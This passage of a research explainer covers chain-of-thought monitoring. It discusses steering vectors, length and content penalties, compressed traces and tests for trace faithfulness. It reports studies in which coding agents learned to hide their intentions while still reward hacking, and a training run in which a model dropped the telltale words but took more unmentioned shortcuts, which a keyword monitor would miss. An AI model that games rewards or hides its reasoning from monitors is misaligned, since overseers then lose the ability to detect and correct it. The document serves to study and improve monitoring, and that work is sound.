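Zhao and colleagues also used the scores to build a steering vector. They averaged the activations at the end of steps scoring at least 0.9 and subtracted the average for steps scoring zero. Adding this vector at one layer to every token of a step should make the model use the step more, and subtracting it should make the model ignore the step.

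They tested both effects with altered steps. In some cases, the model had answered correctly despite the error, so if adding the vector works, the answer should become wrong. In others, the error had led to a wrong answer, which subtracting the vector should correct. The table shows how often the answer flipped on MATH, with a vector built from AMC problems. Each figure comes from the layer where the method worked best.

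| Model | Adding the vector | Adding a random vector | Subtracting the vector | Random vector in the same cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 49.8% | 2.0% | 69.2% | 30.2% |
| Distilled Llama 8B | 14.0% | 5.0% | 54.2% | 47.9% |
| Nemotron 1.5B | 59.5% | 21.5% | 56.3% | 44.6% |

There is good evidence that the vector can make two of the three models use a step. The evidence that it can make a model ignore a step is weaker because random vectors often had the same effect, possibly because any disturbance to a misleading step makes it less misleading.

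Most usefully, when a model had written a correct check but then ignored it and answered wrongly, adding the vector to the check corrected the answer in up to about half of cases.

This matters for reflection steering, which makes the model check its work less often, because activations also affect whether the model uses the checks that remain. A steering vector could reduce how much the answer depends on the trace without changing how the trace looks, and neither counting tokens nor reading carefully would reveal the change.

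### Penalising length and penalising content

A length penalty applies equally to every token, regardless of content. When a penalty targets particular statements instead, a model can avoid it either by behaving differently or by leaving those statements out of its reasoning.

*CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI study from March 2025, tested penalizing coding agents for the content of their reasoning. A second model checked the agents' reasoning traces for reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the intended task. Including this monitor in the training reward produced more capable and better-aligned agents when optimization pressure was low, but under stronger pressure the agents learned to hide their intentions while still cheating.

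*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts also affect the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), shows that open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of related terms, fell by 61% over the run. But signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

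Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and the total also rose by 26%. Unmentioned shortcuts would then have risen from 11 to 46, and mentioned ones would have fallen from 89 to 80. On these assumptions, the model still mentioned most of its shortcuts but used far fewer of the telltale words. A monitor that searched for those words would therefore have shown a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

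In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, such mentions stayed roughly constant. This is evidence that the penalty caused the fall, although the run was small and not part of any production model. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

A length penalty gives the model a much weaker incentive to hide a particular fact. At 0.0001 per token, a 30-token admission reduces the reward by 0.003, the same as any other 30 tokens. But an admission rarely helps the model reach the right answer, so it could be among the first things the model cuts when the token budget is tight.

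Banning reflection words while the model runs is closer to a content penalty, though it involves no training. A model can still check its work using different words, so the absence of the banned words does not show that it has stopped checking.

### Whether shorter traces are less faithful

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker, Anwar, et al., 2026) gives the most direct evidence that training a model to compress its reasoning can make that reasoning harder to monitor. It studied models whose traces had become harder to monitor for one of three reasons, one of which was compression training. Further training then rewarded traces that helped a reader predict the model's output, and monitorability improved in all three cases.

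Compression can therefore make traces harder to monitor, and developers can restore at least some of the lost monitorability. The result doesn't show how much an ordinary length penalty reduces monitorability, because these models were deliberate examples of poor monitorability. A trace can also predict the output without explaining it, for instance by stating the answer in its first line.

Other results suggest that a shorter trace can keep the influential steps. Multiplying the columns of the Thinking Machines table gives the number of steps per problem that scored 0.3 or more, which is about 1.8 for Qwen3.5-4B, 3.0 for Qwen3.6-27B and 2.2 for DeepSeek-V3.1. DeepSeek's traces had less than half as many steps as the other models' traces, but a similar number of influential ones. These are different models, though, and shortening one model's traces might not have the same effect.

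Experiments on damaged traces suggest the same thing. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) altered the reasoning given to 13 models and had them complete the problem. Small models lost about 10% of their accuracy when steps were skipped, 0 to 6% when unnecessary steps were added, and 50% to 60% when arithmetic errors were introduced. Larger models lost much less accuracy from the arithmetic errors. So a model that is unaffected by a wrong number may have ignored the text, or it may have used the text and corrected the error.

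The steering experiments described earlier mostly compared accuracy, length and the amount of checking. These measurements cannot show whether steering makes the remaining text more or less faithful.

### Reasoning without visible text

A shortened trace is better evidence of how a model reached its answer when the model is too weak to solve the problem without written reasoning. In that case, a correct answer suggests that the trace contains most of the necessary work. A stronger model that can solve the problem without writing anything may have done some of the work outside the trace.

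AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. Frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when told to.

In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues found that models that predict text better after their initial training can also do more without written reasoning, and that some architecture changes increase this ability further. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what it writes. The researchers call the ability to reason silently and the ability to control written output imperfect proxies for monitorability, since a model that can reason silently may still write its reasoning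 down. Even so, a method of controlling reasoning that left one model's traces informative may not do so for its successor.

### What to measure before and after

A developer needs a baseline from the uncontrolled model, because traces leave things out even without pressure. AISI found that every model it tested for cheating attempted to cheat, often without reasoning about it in its traces. The developer should also use the same monitor for both models, because monitorability depends on both the monitor and the model, as OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* points out.

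The developer can first run the test problems with an empty thinking block. Problems the model still solves are of little use for testing whether it needs its reasoning trace, so the remaining tests should include enough problems that it fails without the trace.

To help tell whether a model has stopped checking its reasoning or has only stopped writing the checks down, a developer can insert a mistake into a trace and let the model continue. The developer then records how often the model still reaches the right answer and, in those cases, how often the trace mentions the mistake.

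| Recovery after the control | Mentions of the mistake | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The control removed little of value |
| Lower | Unchanged | The model checks less, but still reports what it finds |
| Unchanged | Lower | The model still corrects mistakes, but no longer says so |
| Lower | Lower | The control has reduced both |

Three more comparisons cover what this test misses:

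- Put a hint in the question, such as a suggested answer. Among the responses that the hint changed, count how many traces mention it.
- Give the model tasks with a shortcut that a program can detect from its actions. Count the shortcuts that the trace does not mention, and the total number of shortcuts.
- Score the steps as Zhao and colleagues do, and count the influential steps per problem. Their share can mislead. If a control cuts a trace from 30 steps to 10 and the influential ones from three to two, their share doubles from 10% to 20% although one of them has gone.

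These tests need more cases than researchers often use. If traces mention the hint in 60 of 100 cases before the control is applied and in 50 of 100 after, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 14 points, so the drop could be due to chance. Detecting a drop of that size reliably would take about 400 cases in each condition.
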